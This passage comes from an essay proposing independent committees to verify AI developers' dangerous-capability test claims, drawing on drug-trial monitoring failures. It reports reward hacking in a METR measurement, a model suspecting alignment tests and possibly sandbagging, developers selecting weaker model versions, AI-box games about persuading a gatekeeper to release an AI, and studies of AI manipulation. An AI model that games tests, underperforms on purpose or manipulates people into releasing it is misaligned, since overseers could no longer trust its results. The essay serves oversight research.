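The FDA noticed the excess deaths anyway. On 5 December 2001 it asked Merck whether the trial's safety monitoring board knew about them and had commented on the ethics of continuing. Merck replied that there was no board. It hadn't told the ethics boards at the individual trial sites either, because it didn't believe there was a safety issue. Merck described the differences as small and most consistent with chance.

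Protocol 078 continued for about two more years, during which another 20 people assigned to Vioxx and 12 assigned to placebo died. Psaty and Kronmal believe that a committee would have stopped the trial early. This is uncertain, because VIGOR's committee saw worrying figures and let its trial continue. But that committee could weigh the figures against a real benefit for the stomach. Protocol 078 showed no benefit to weigh against the deaths, and the people taking Vioxx were more likely than the placebo group to develop Alzheimer's.

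Psaty and Kronmal want every large trial to have a committee, especially when the drug has known serious risks, and they want public trial registries to include information about the committee. Adding this information would take almost no effort. The FDA had assumed that protocol 078 had a committee, and a registry entry could have corrected that assumption years before Merck's letter did.

A committee eventually helped end sales of Vioxx. It was monitoring a trial that compared the drug with a placebo for preventing colon polyps, and recommended stopping because of a significant increase in cardiovascular problems. Merck withdrew Vioxx on 30 September 2004, as Nissen recounts in *ADAPT* (2006). The decision was easier than in VIGOR because the difference could not be explained by the placebo protecting the heart. Nissen mainly discusses the opposite mistake. He argues that the organisers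 of ADAPT, a trial of anti-inflammatory drugs for preventing Alzheimer's, stopped it too early and without a rigorous procedure, and so produced data that nobody can reliably interpret.

### LIGHT: a sponsor that broke the secrecy

The LIGHT trial collapsed even though its committee did nothing obviously wrong. Earlier studies of the weight-loss drug Contrave had found that it raised heart rate and blood pressure, so the FDA wanted evidence that it didn't cause heart attacks or strokes. To avoid a wait of several years, the FDA let the drug's developer, Orexigen, sell Contrave once an interim analysis, at a quarter of the expected events, ruled out a doubling of cardiovascular risk. The full trial would then have to rule out a 40% increase.

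Orexigen therefore needed to see the interim result, which most sponsors never do. The terms restricted the unblinded data to the employees handling the FDA application. TCTMD's *Controversial LIGHT Trial Now Published but Fails to Illuminate CV Risks* (2016), a report in a cardiology news outlet, describes what happened next. The analysis ruled out a doubling of risk, and FDA approved Contrave in 2014. The analysis also showed 41% fewer major cardiovascular events on the drug than on placebo, a hazard ratio of 0.59. According to FDA, Orexigen shared the result widely inside the company and with business partners. It then claimed a cardiovascular benefit in two public documents, a patent application and a filing with the US financial regulator. Steven Nissen, who led LIGHT, said that he and others had pleaded with the company not to do this.

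The 41% reduction was weak evidence of benefit from the start. The next analysis, at half of the expected events, included 192 events, so the first, at a quarter, must have included about 96. If the groups were about the same size, a 41% reduction means roughly 36 events on Contrave and 60 on placebo, which gives a *z* of about 2.5. An O'Brien–Fleming rule would require a *z* above 4 at the first of four looks, so a committee following such a rule would not have declared a benefit. The analysis was meant to rule out harm in any case.

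By the second analysis, the totals were 90 events on Contrave and 102 on placebo, a ratio of about 0.88. Subtracting the estimated first-quarter figures leaves about 54 new events on Contrave and 42 on placebo, so the drug group had done somewhat worse since the result that Orexigen publicised. Both differences look like noise. The final analysis, at 64% of the expected events, found no difference between the groups.

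By then the investigators had abandoned the trial. Nissen told TCTMD they had no choice, because participants could leave and get Contrave from their own doctors, and doctors might hesitate to assign anyone to a placebo after reading about a 41% reduction. Joshua Sharfstein and Bruce Psaty disagreed in an editorial published alongside the results. They thought the investigators could have saved the trial by releasing the second analysis to counter the company's claim. This might have worked, though the trial was already weakened because only 37.5% of the Contrave group and 26.3% of the placebo group were still taking their pills after a year. Because the trial stopped early, nobody knew whether Contrave raised cardiovascular risk by 40%. Nissen began a second trial, which in 2016 he expected to take another four or five years.

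LIGHT already had a secrecy rule, and Orexigen broke it. To remove the temptation, Sharfstein suggested that the trial's investigators report interim results directly to FDA rather than through the company. FDA could then approve the drug, and the company would learn only that it had passed. This wouldn't work for a verification committee, since an AI developer has its own transcripts from the start. Sharfstein and Psaty's other idea transfers better. If a sponsor publicised a misleading part of a confidential record, people who knew the rest could publish enough of it to correct the impression.

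### AstraZeneca: a committee that objected

On 22 March 2021, AstraZeneca announced that its COVID-19 vaccine was 79% effective at preventing symptomatic illness in a large US trial. This means vaccinated people fell ill at about 21% of the rate in the placebo group. Journalists around the world reported the figure.

The trial's monitoring committee knew that the company had newer data, which suggested an efficacy of between 69% and 74%. That evening, according to Time, the committee wrote to AstraZeneca and two US government agencies, objecting that the company had chosen to report older data that made the vaccine look better. One agency had helped to fund the trial, and the other was the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), whose director, Anthony Fauci, represented the government in the vaccine trials.

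NIAID made the dispute public the next day. It said the committee was concerned that AstraZeneca "may have provided an incomplete view of the efficacy data" and urged the company to publish up-to-date figures. AstraZeneca promised to release its primary analysis within 48 hours. That analysis showed an efficacy of 76%.

The AstraZeneca case is the closest precedent for what a verification committee would do. The company made a public claim from data that outsiders couldn't see, and independent experts who had seen the data judged the claim misleading. The public learned of this without seeing the data, and the company replaced its number within days. The committee objected because AstraZeneca had left out newer, less favorable results, not because it had fabricated any. An AI developer could mislead in the same way by reporting an early round of tests and leaving out a later one that went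 worse.

The committee was in an unusually strong position. It had about a dozen members and was overseeing several companies' vaccine trials, so its future didn't depend on pleasing AstraZeneca. It already had the newer data, and it could complain to a government agency. The FDA was also due to analyse all the data before deciding whether to authorise the vaccine, and Fauci was confident that "the truth will come out" then, whatever the company announced.

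The committee objected in private, and the public heard about it because NIAID chose to disclose it. If NIAID had stayed silent, AstraZeneca could have published its primary analysis a few weeks later, and few people would have noticed that it differed from the earlier announcement. Two rules would have made the outcome less dependent on one agency. One would have required the company to show the committee any announcement of results before releasing it. The other would have allowed the committee to publish its objection if the company ignored it.

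There is a case against the committee speaking out so quickly. The final figure was only three points below the announced one and above the range in the committee's letter. Several countries had just paused use of the vaccine over concerns about blood clots, and Fauci thought the episode could further erode confidence in it. Some people may have refused a good vaccine because of an argument over a few percentage points. But Fauci blamed the company, calling its choice "an unforced error", which seems fair, since AstraZeneca could have avoided the dispute by waiting for the newer analysis or by mentioning in its announcement that more recent results looked slightly worse. The committee might have done less damage by stating how much the difference mattered, as Fauci tried to do when he told reporters that the newer data weren't bad, just not as good.

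### How often do committees fail?

Nobody seems to have measured how often trial committees fail. The well-known cases drew attention because something went badly wrong, so they can't show how many other committees made similar mistakes or did their jobs well. When a committee rightly lets a trial continue, there is usually nothing to report.

The sample is also unrepresentative because of how the cases came to light. The details of protocol 078 and much of what is known about VIGOR emerged from lawsuits by people who had taken Vioxx, a drug prescribed millions of times. If a committee had made the same mistakes with an obscure drug, its minutes might never have been read in court. Orexigen's claim became known because the company put it in public filings, and the AstraZeneca dispute became public because a government agency was involved. If a committee accepted a sponsor's explanation and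 the drug turned out to be only slightly harmful, the failure would probably leave no public trace.

Nissen told TCTMD that LIGHT was the first breakdown he knew of in FDA's two-step process, and named two diabetes drugs, saxagliptin and alogliptin, that had gone through it without trouble. This suggests that such leaks are uncommon, but it is one investigator's recollection of a small number of trials. Official oversight doesn't provide better evidence of how often they happen. Psaty and Kronmal, discussing a report by a US government inspector general, note that FDA couldn't identify all the trials under way, carried out few inspections, and tended to use them to verify data after the fact. Fernandes and colleagues found that published trial reports rarely include much information about their committees either.

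A proper study would take a random sample of finished trials and obtain the closed minutes and the data behind each interim review. Independent experts would then decide what they would have recommended, without knowing which trial it was or how it turned out, because hindsight would make every committee that missed a real danger look negligent. FDA can already request these minutes and data, so such a study looks feasible for trials submitted to it, if FDA were willing to take part.

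## What could a committee certify about a dangerous capability test, and how would it check?

The invented developer announced that its model had failed a weapons-related test 2,000 times and was therefore below its threshold. To check that announcement, a committee would have to check four claims, each harder than the one before:

- The records are complete: the model made these 2,000 attempts and no others.
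- The grading is right: all 2,000 answers really were failures.
- The elicitation was strong enough: the model would also have failed with better prompts, better tools or more computing time.
- The result supports the safety conclusion: a model that fails this test isn't dangerous in the way the threshold describes.

The committee should report on each claim separately, because a single overall verdict would hide which part of the evaluation was weak. For example, a developer can keep perfect records and grade every answer correctly but still be wrong about the danger because it chose a poor test.

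The reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues is a useful checklist for the file the developer hands over. Its 28 criteria cover what the test is meant to measure, how the evaluators built and graded it, how they elicited the model's abilities, how the model scored, and how the developer interpreted the scores. A report earns full, half or no credit on each criterion, and it loses no credit for leaving out hazardous details that the developer shows to an independent party. The standard rates only the reporting, so a developer could earn full marks for clearly describing a bad test, and the committee would have to notice that the test was bad.

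### What the committee would need to see

| Claim | Records | Access to the model | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete records | Log of every run, server usage records, pilot and discarded runs | None | Mostly fact |
| Correct grading | Transcripts, marking guide, original marks | None | Mostly fact, with expert judgement on borderline answers |
| Strong elicitation | Transcripts with the model's reasoning, prompts, tools, budgets | Running the tested version without safeguards, ideally with extra training | Experiment, then judgement |
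| Sound safety conclusion | Threshold, threat model, other test results | Confirming that the tested and released versions match | Judgement |

A threat model is an account of who might cause the harm and how the AI model would help them.

Outsiders rarely get all of this. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access. At the lowest, AL1, outside evaluators can question the model, see its reasoning and switch off its safety filters, but they get only brief assertions about the developer's own tests. OpenAI, for example, assured METR that the company's internal results didn't contradict METR's findings. At AL2, evaluators can also train the model on their own data, and they get a detailed description of the developer's methods. They get full internal reports and transcripts only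 at AL3, along with complete access to the model's inner workings.

A verification committee needs the AL3 records, but AL1 or AL2 access to the model would usually be enough, so it doesn't fit neatly into any one of these levels. Much of the security risk at AL3 comes from access to the model's internals, which could help someone reconstruct or steal it. Reading 2,000 of the model's answers wouldn't let anyone steal it. Charnock and colleagues accept that developers can mix levels, so a developer could give the committee full access to its records but only partial access to its model. OpenAI has already shown transcripts to outsiders, in the review of its gpt-oss tests.

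*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written with support from Google, draws on 39 experts to list seven security risks of outside access. The most important for reading transcripts are accidental exposure, stolen login details and accounts that stay open after the work ends. Charnock and colleagues suggest accounts that expire automatically, records of who opened which file, and document rooms on the developer's premises. For hazardous biology, the safest choice seems to be a reading room that no copies leave.

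In the table by Hurel and colleagues, only the deepest level of access includes threat models. The committee would have to insist on seeing them, because it can't judge the safety conclusion without knowing what danger the developer had in mind.

The committee would also need enough time. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets out how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act, treats 20 business days as appropriate for most outside evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, the outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had about a week. The code also calls for appropriate access but does not define "appropriate".

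### Registering the claim and fixing the records

Before the counted runs begin, the developer should give the committee a dated document that describes the planned test and states what result would count as safe. In the invented case, the document might specify 40 questions with 50 attempts at each, the model version, the tools and computing budget, the marking guide, and the grounds for discarding a run as a technical fault. Suppose it sets the safety threshold at a success rate below one attempt in 500, or 0.2%.

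With no successes in 2,000 attempts, the developer can rule out rates above about 0.15% with 95% confidence, so the claim holds. With one success, it can rule out only rates above about 0.24%, and the claim fails. A single wrongly marked answer would therefore change the conclusion. (Both figures treat the attempts as independent. Fifty attempts at the same question partly repeat one another, so the real uncertainty is larger.)

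McCaslin and colleagues want developers to state which scores would show that a dangerous ability is present or absent, and whether they chose those scores before running the test. In one of their examples, a developer registers in advance that a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, on a laboratory troubleshooting test would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert ability.

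Registration shouldn't stop evaluators from fixing a broken test. In another of their examples, a team first tries its set-up on some of the questions, reads the transcripts for spurious failures, and improves the prompts and tools. This is good practice, and the developer can register after this pilot stage, provided the pilot runs stay in the log, labelled as pilots. Otherwise the developer could later call any series that went badly a pilot.

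The developer then has to record a cryptographic hash of its records, so that any later change can be detected. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to a long transcript either, so the developer can publish the hash of a hazardous log without revealing its contents. When the committee receives the log, it computes the hash again and checks that it matches the published one.

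The developer should create a log entry whenever a run starts, before anyone knows the result, and include the hash of the previous entry in each new one. It should send the latest hash to the committee every hour or so. If it later deletes run 1,207, every hash from that point on changes and no longer matches the ones the committee holds. A single hash computed after the last run would show only that nobody has changed the log since then, and the developer could have deleted the bad runs before computing it.

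*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) proposes keeping such records on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. This would help if nobody trusted the committee to keep the hashes, but publishing them in two or three places would probably work as well. The paper also suggests hashing the model itself, so that an evaluator can confirm that nobody has swapped it for a less dangerous one.

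### Regrading the answers

Once the log is fixed, the committee can draw a random sample of transcripts. It must choose the sample itself, after receiving the final hash, or the developer could alter the transcripts it knew the committee would read.

Suppose the committee regrades 300 of the 2,000, chosen at random, and finds no errors. If 1% of the marks were wrong, a sample that size would have about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of missing every wrong one. The committee can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%.

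This is less reassuring than it sounds, because 1% of 2,000 answers is 20. If there were 18 hidden successes, a rate of 0.9% and more than four times the registered limit, a sample of 300 would miss all of them slightly more than 5% of the time. If the committee has no other reason to trust the original grading, regrading 300 answers supports about as strong a claim as running the test only 300 times.

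The next table gives the chance that a sample contains at least one wrongly marked success. If there are *k* wrongly marked successes and the committee reads *n* transcripts, the chance is roughly 1 − (1 − *n*/2000)^*k*.

| Transcripts read | 1 hidden success | 5 hidden | 10 hidden | 20 hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 300 | 15% | 56% | 80% | 96% |
| 520 | 26% | 78% | 95% | over 99% |
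| 1,000 | 50% | 97% | over 99% | over 99% |

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of ten hidden successes, the committee has to read about 520 transcripts. If there is only one hidden success, it has to read 1,900. These figures assume that the committee's graders recognise every success they see. If they recognise only 80% of the successes they see, the chance of finding at least one of ten in a sample of 300 falls from 80% to about 72%.

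McCaslin and colleagues give an example of good practice in which three biologists regrade a random 10% of answers, 192 out of 1,920, to check an automatic grader. If the grader had missed ten successes, there would be about a 35% chance that the sample contained none of them. In the same example, the correlation between the experts' marks and the grader's is about 0.8. The invented developer couldn't use this statistic, because a correlation can't be calculated when every mark is zero.

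For a test with short answers, the committee should probably read every answer. In another example, graders spend an average of eight minutes on each question. At that speed, 2,000 answers would take one person 267 hours, or three people about 89 hours each, which fits within 20 business days. That is little work if a wrong conclusion could mean releasing a model that helps people build weapons.

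When each transcript records hours of work by an AI agent, the committee can't realistically read them all. It could have another AI model screen every transcript for possible successes, then read the flagged ones and a random sample of the rest. A screen that recognised nine successes in ten would have a 90% chance of flagging a single hidden success, while a random sample of 300 would have a 15% chance of including it. Sending hazardous transcripts to another company's model would break their secrecy, so the committee should use a model whose weights it can download and run on an isolated computer.

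The committee should also test the original grader on answers known to be correct. If the grader recognises all 100 correct answers, the committee can be fairly confident that the grader misses less than 3% of successes. In that case, 2,000 marks of zero still rule out success rates above about 0.155%, which is almost as good as the original figure. This check supports the developer's claim far more than regrading 300 failures does.

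Finding 100 correct answers to a weapons question would be difficult. Writing them would create new hazardous material, and none can come from the model if it has never succeeded. If human experts took the same test for comparison, the committee could use their answers, perhaps rewritten in the model's style. The committee would still need to regrade some real transcripts, because the model might make a correct suggestion in a form that none of the prepared answers had.

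Prepared answers also help keep the regrading blind. Hiding the original marks achieves little if the graders have read in the news that the model failed every time, because they may stop looking carefully after the first hundred failures. If the committee mixes in some prepared correct answers without saying how many, the graders have a reason to keep looking, and the committee can measure how many of those answers they miss.

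The committee should agree in advance to read every transcript if it confirms even one success in its sample. That success would already disprove the claim that the model failed every time, and the total would still be uncertain. With one success in a sample of 300, the estimate for all 2,000 transcripts would be about seven, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from one to nearly 40.

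### Runs that nobody handed over

The committee can't find missing runs by reading the ones it has. In the earlier example, the developer threw out 40 runs. If five of those were successes, the committee wouldn't find them even if it read all of the other 2,000.

The committee needs a second record that the evaluation team doesn't control. The servers that run the model usually count tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. If the 2,000 transcripts add up to 10 million tokens and the servers counted 10.2 million for the same test, the extra 200,000 are enough for about 40 more runs, at an average of 5,000 tokens per transcript. The committee can then ask for those transcripts. It can also check whether any of the 40 questions has fewer than 50 attempts, and ask the staff who ran the test whether they ran it at any other time.

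A determined developer could still run the test on other computers and never mention it. It could also test several versions of the model and submit the records of the weakest. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that some companies have tested multiple versions of a model to get the best score on ordinary benchmarks, and a developer could use the same method to get a low score on a dangerous capability test. At most, the committee can certify that it compared the log with certain other records and found no sign of missing runs. It should name those records, since a log that matches the central billing system is much better evidence than one that matches the evaluation team's own spreadsheet.

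### Did the test bring out what the model can do?

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) offers advice based on the company's experience with outside evaluators. It says that a model's score now depends heavily on its "harness", the prompts, tools, memory and retry rules around it. For example, GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking exercises when the harness condensed earlier work so that the model didn't lose track of it. In a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget.

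This means 2,000 failures on a small budget may reveal little about what the model could do on a large one. OpenAI calls avoidable weak elicitation a measurement failure, and wants evaluators to describe a score that is still rising as a lower bound. It also asks evaluators to run its models at least once through Codex, its coding agent, so that they don't test a weaker setup than ordinary users have. OpenAI has an interest in how people test its models, but this advice would tend to make them look more dangerous, which is a reason to take it seriously.

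The committee can learn a good deal about elicitation from the transcripts alone. It can count how often the model refused, ran out of tokens or lost access to a tool. It can also look for questions that nobody could have answered, perhaps because a file was missing or the marking guide required a detail that the question didn't ask for. If 12 of the 40 questions are unsolvable, 600 of the 2,000 failures are not evidence about the model's ability. With no successes in the other 1,400 attempts, the committee could rule out only success rates above about 0.21%, which would not be enough to support the registered claim.

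Reading transcripts can also lower an estimate of what a model can do. METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. According to OpenAI, METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours, but human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from "reward hacking", in which a model exploits a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. Removing those successes cut the estimate to about six hours. The invented developer has no successes to remove, but the example shows how much checking transcripts can change a result.

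Some models may also fail on purpose. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, told GPT-5.5 that high scores might lead its developer to block its release or remove some of its knowledge. The model still answered nearly every question correctly, but in 52% of these runs its reasoning contained clear signs that it suspected a test of its alignment. There were no such signs in the comparison runs. A committee could not learn this from the scores alone, so it also needs the model's written reasoning, though that may omit some of what affects the model's behaviour.

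After reading the transcripts, the committee should rerun part of the test, though this is harder when the test involves human participants. The new answers won't match the old ones word for word, because models generate text partly at random. But if the model refuses 40% of the questions in the reruns and the original transcripts contain no refusals, the committee has probably received a different model or a false log.

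Other reruns should give the model a better chance of success, for instance by allowing it ten times the token budget. If the larger budget raises the success rate to 5%, 100 reruns will almost certainly produce at least one success. If it raises the rate to only 1%, the chance of seeing a success is 63%, and 100 failures would rule out only rates above about 3%. Reruns on this scale can reveal very weak elicitation, but they can't confirm that the success rate is at most 0.2%.

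The committee should do these reruns on versions of the model with and without safeguards. The version without them is relevant because a malicious user may find a way around the safeguards, but it may not show the model's full capability. McCaslin and colleagues point to two chemical and biological tests in which an OpenAI model scored higher with its safeguards than without them, possibly because the training that stops a model from refusing can also make it less capable.

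A committee could certify that the developer's elicitation met a stated standard, such as using the best publicly available tools and a budget that the attackers in the threat model could afford. It couldn't certify that the elicitation was strong enough in general, because someone may invent a better method next month. Whether the standard is high enough is a judgement, and trying more methods makes that judgement better informed. Charnock and colleagues argue that access to a model's internals would help evaluators uncover hidden abilities, but as of January 2026, outside evaluators hadn't tried such access on any closed model.

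### Does failing the test mean the model is safe?

A failure is most reassuring when the test is easier than the real task. If a model can't answer multiple-choice questions about laboratory work, it probably can't guide someone through an experiment. But suppose the invented developer asked its model to plan a weapon from start to finish. Even if the model failed 2,000 times, it might still be able to help a trained person with the one step they were stuck on. The committee should ask what the developer would have concluded from a success, and whether failure supports the opposite conclusion.

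How much risk a low success rate poses also depends on how many attempts an attacker can afford. OpenAI suggests reporting the expected cost per success when evaluators can measure success over repeated attempts. The invented developer has ruled out success rates above 0.15%, but the true rate could be just below that. If each attempt costs $2, one success at that rate would cost about $1,300 on average. McCaslin and colleagues use a threat model in which a small group of novices has about $15,000. That group could afford 7,500 attempts and might get about 11 successes.

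A model's correct answers are more useful to an attacker who can identify them. Someone who asks for code to break into a computer can run each answer and see whether it works. A novice with 7,500 biological weapons protocols can't easily tell which 11 are right, and testing them in a laboratory would be slow and dangerous. The same success rate could therefore be alarming for hacking but tolerable for biology, unless the attacker can identify the correct answers another way.

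The committee can check the factual parts of the safety argument, such as whether the developer changed its threshold after seeing the results or tested the version it later released. The rest is expert opinion. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state what evidence would prove their conclusion wrong, how long they had to interpret the results before release, and whether anyone involved disagreed. The committee should also say whether its own members disagreed, because a split among experts is useful information for the public.

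### What could cryptography and hardware check?

A committee asks the public to trust its members. Some technical methods could reduce how much trust it needs.

One tool is the secure enclave, an area of a processor whose contents even the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or change. The chip signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program inside. A developer could load its model into an enclave and the committee could load its questions, without either seeing what the other loaded. Or the enclave could hold the transcripts and a grading program that both sides had inspected, and release only the totals.

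In 2025, Tlaie and Farrell considered enclaves the most promising way to protect private inputs, but didn't know whether they could handle models with billions of parameters. The technology has since become easier to use. *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a blog post by the software firm noze, describes hardware attestation as available now, but says the protection declared for the H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, doesn't extend to sophisticated physical attacks. This gap is serious if the chip is in the developer's building, because the developer is the party being examined. A committee could reduce the problem by using a computer that belongs to someone other than the developer.

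A zero-knowledge proof works regardless of who owns the computer running the model. The developer first publishes a commitment to its model, which is much like a hash of the weights. When the model produces an answer, the developer also produces a proof that the committed model generated it. Anyone with the proof and the commitment can check this without seeing the weights.

Until recently, such proofs took far too much computation for large models. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (February 2026) reports that the best methods are thousands of times slower than running the model normally. To reduce the computation, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) propose lighter proofs in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, and Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) take compact fingerprints of a model's internal calculations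 in *TOPLOC*. These fingerprints can reveal that someone has modified the model, but the person checking a fingerprint has to run the same model, so this works best when the weights are public or the committee has access to them.

The computation needed for provable inference fell sharply in November 2026, when Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced the prototype FlashProve. Anthropic built it with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, and tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters. In *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that it required about 72 times as much computation per GPU as normal use, rising to 94 times under the heaviest load. One H100 GPU could prove about 110 tokens per second. A proof for a 1,024-token request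 was about 19 megabytes and took 17 seconds to check.

A 72-fold overhead would be prohibitive for a popular chatbot but not for a small test. If each of the 2,000 transcripts had 1,024 tokens, one H100 could prove them all in a little over five hours, and the committee could check the proofs in less than ten hours. But a run of 10 million tokens would take one H100 about 25 hours to prove, even if the speed didn't drop for longer texts, and 2,000 such runs would take almost six years. The developer could shorten this by using many chips or by proving only the runs that the committee drew at random.

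These proofs would show whether the tested model is the one the public gets, which the committee otherwise can't check well. The developer would use the same commitment for the test and for its public service, and prove that a few randomly chosen public answers came from the committed model. The proofs wouldn't cover the filters and other software around the model, and the system is still a prototype. Anthropic checked the mathematics of the protocol by computer, but warns that the paper, the checked protocol and the running code may not match exactly. It also hasn't formally verified the program that creates the proofs.

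In principle, a developer could go further and prove that a particular AI grader had marked all 2,000 transcripts as failures, without showing anyone the transcripts. Tlaie and Farrell mention early proposals for proving evaluation results this way. The public could then check the count. But the proof would still be valid if the grader was wrong, if the token budget was too small, or if the developer had done 40 more runs without proving their results. Nor can any proof establish that the developer asked the right questions. People would still have to look for missing runs, test the grader and judge the elicitation.

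### What the committee would publish

The finding should be specific enough that the developer can't use the committee's approval of one claim to support another. In the invented case, it might read:

- Records: The servers recorded 2,040 runs, and we found no sign of others. The developer excluded 40 as technical faults. We read all 40 and agree about 38. The other two were valid failures.
- Grading: We read every transcript and found no successes. The original grader recognised 97 of 100 correct answers.
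- Elicitation: The developer used the tools and budget it had registered. We reran 100 attempts with ten times the budget and saw no successes, which rules out success rates above about 3% at that budget.
- Safety conclusion: Four of our five members agree that the model is below the threshold. One believes the test was too hard to rule out useful help with individual steps.

Even a short finding can reveal hazardous information. If the committee named the question on which the model came closest to succeeding, it might point a malicious reader toward the most promising route. The committee should leave out such details and have someone who knows the hazards read the finding before it is published.

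## What is different about tests of manipulation?

A manipulation test produces a record of a real person changing their mind under pressure. The record may show what that person believes, what they fear and which argument persuaded them. Somebody else might also reuse a successful conversation as a script. The best-known withheld transcripts of this kind come from a game in which a human played the AI.

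### The AI-box experiments

In the early 2000s, people discussing AI risk online often suggested keeping a dangerous AI on an isolated computer and only talking to it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the subject, thought a sufficiently intelligent AI would persuade someone to let it out. He offered to play the AI in a private text chat with a "gatekeeper" who couldn't imagine giving in. They would talk for at least two hours, and if the gatekeeper didn't let the AI out, Yudkowsky would pay $10.

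Yudkowsky's page on the experiment lists two games, against Nathan Russell in March 2002 for $10 and David McFadzean that July for $20. Both men let him out. The players had agreed only on secrecy and the two-hour minimum. Yudkowsky wrote fuller rules afterwards and says he had already followed those for the AI player. Under these rules, the AI player can't offer real-world inducements such as money, and doesn't win by tricking the gatekeeper into typing the wrong words. The gatekeeper must keep talking, but may ignore logic, drop out of character or say no for two hours. Neither player may reveal more than the result unless both agree.

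Yudkowsky's essay *Shut up and do the impossible!* describes three more games, which he played after people began offering him stakes in the thousands of dollars. He won the first, lost the next two and stopped because he didn't like the person he became when he started to lose. These gatekeepers also seemed to him more curious than convinced. Because the stakes and the type of opponent changed together, nobody can tell whether either affected the results. Three wins in five games fits a success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. On his own page, Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

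From the players' public statements, it seems fairly clear that in the first two games, people who had expected to refuse ended up agreeing to release the AI. When a critic asked what would happen if the AI player lied, Yudkowsky replied in *Re: AI-Box Experiments* (2002) that the gatekeeper decides what breaks the rules and has to send the message announcing the release. The AI player therefore can't just claim a win.

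Nobody outside the experiment knows why they agreed. Yudkowsky may have convinced them, within the story, that the AI was trustworthy. He may have worn them down. Or he may have argued that a win would make the public take AI risk seriously, which would work only in a game and would arguably break the rule against real-world inducements. Each explanation would have different implications for a real AI. His only hint is that he used no clever trick and "just did it the hard way". A commenter on the LessWrong forum discussion *About the AI box experiment* objected that the public has to trust that he acted in good faith. A single independent reader of the logs could have said whether he kept to the rules, without revealing anything else.

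Yudkowsky's reason for wanting secrecy was different from the reasons that apply to weapons tests. He expected anyone who read the logs to say that the argument wouldn't have worked on them. Committee members would have the same problem, because they would know that manipulation was coming and would have nothing at stake. They should use the transcript to judge what the AI did, and the participants' actions to judge how well it worked.

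The cryptographer Hal Finney suggested a partial remedy, which Yudkowsky added to the page. Outsiders would question the gatekeeper in public before the game. The conversation would show how firmly the gatekeeper believed in refusing, and it could be safely published because the persuasion hadn't started yet.

### What larger studies have found

Recent studies measure belief before and after the conversation, and compare thousands of people instead of five. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants rated their view of a public policy, an investment or a health supplement on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read one-sided information on flip cards. The rest had at least five exchanges with the model, which argued for one side. Some of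 them talked to a version that had a hidden goal and was told not to deceive anyone, and others to a version that was told to use manipulative tactics.

The table covers participants who started out opposed to the side that the cards or the model favoured, and gives the share who switched.

| Subject | Flip cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
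| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Health supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |

On investments and policy, the model clearly beat the cards, but the instruction to manipulate made no significant difference to how many people switched. The instruction did make a large difference to what the model wrote. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of its responses contained a manipulative tactic with the instruction and 8.8% without it. Counting tactics is therefore a poor way to predict how many people a model will persuade.

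The effects on behaviour were smaller. About 40% of people who discussed policy with the manipulative version agreed to sign a petition, against 34% of those who read the cards. About 15% of the first group and 12% of the second donated part of their bonus, a difference that could be due to chance.

Flip cards are a fairly weak comparison for AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. On a 100-point scale of agreement with a political position, AI moved people about 13 points more than the control group's neutral chat about a non-political topic did, compared with about 8 points for elite competitive debaters and about 5 for ordinary people. In a separate test with real money, AI raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a £1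 bonus, while professional canvassers raised them by 7 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. This fits earlier work that Akbulut and colleagues cite. Lin and colleagues found in 2025 that AI persuaded voters in the US, Canada and Poland mainly with relevant facts and evidence.

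### The Zurich experiment

The people in those studies had agreed to take part in research, but between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich tested AI on people who hadn't. They used r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion, invite others to argue against it and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. The researchers posted AI-written comments from accounts that looked human.

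Their summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), reports that 17% of the comments earned a delta when the model saw only the post, and 18% did when another model had first inferred the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts. The human baseline was about 3%.

A committee could question these numbers because the researchers commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, dropping every post that had since disappeared from the forum. If none of the dropped posts would have produced a delta, and the experimental groups were of similar size, the overall rate would fall from about 15% to under 7%, which is still above the baseline but by a much smaller margin.

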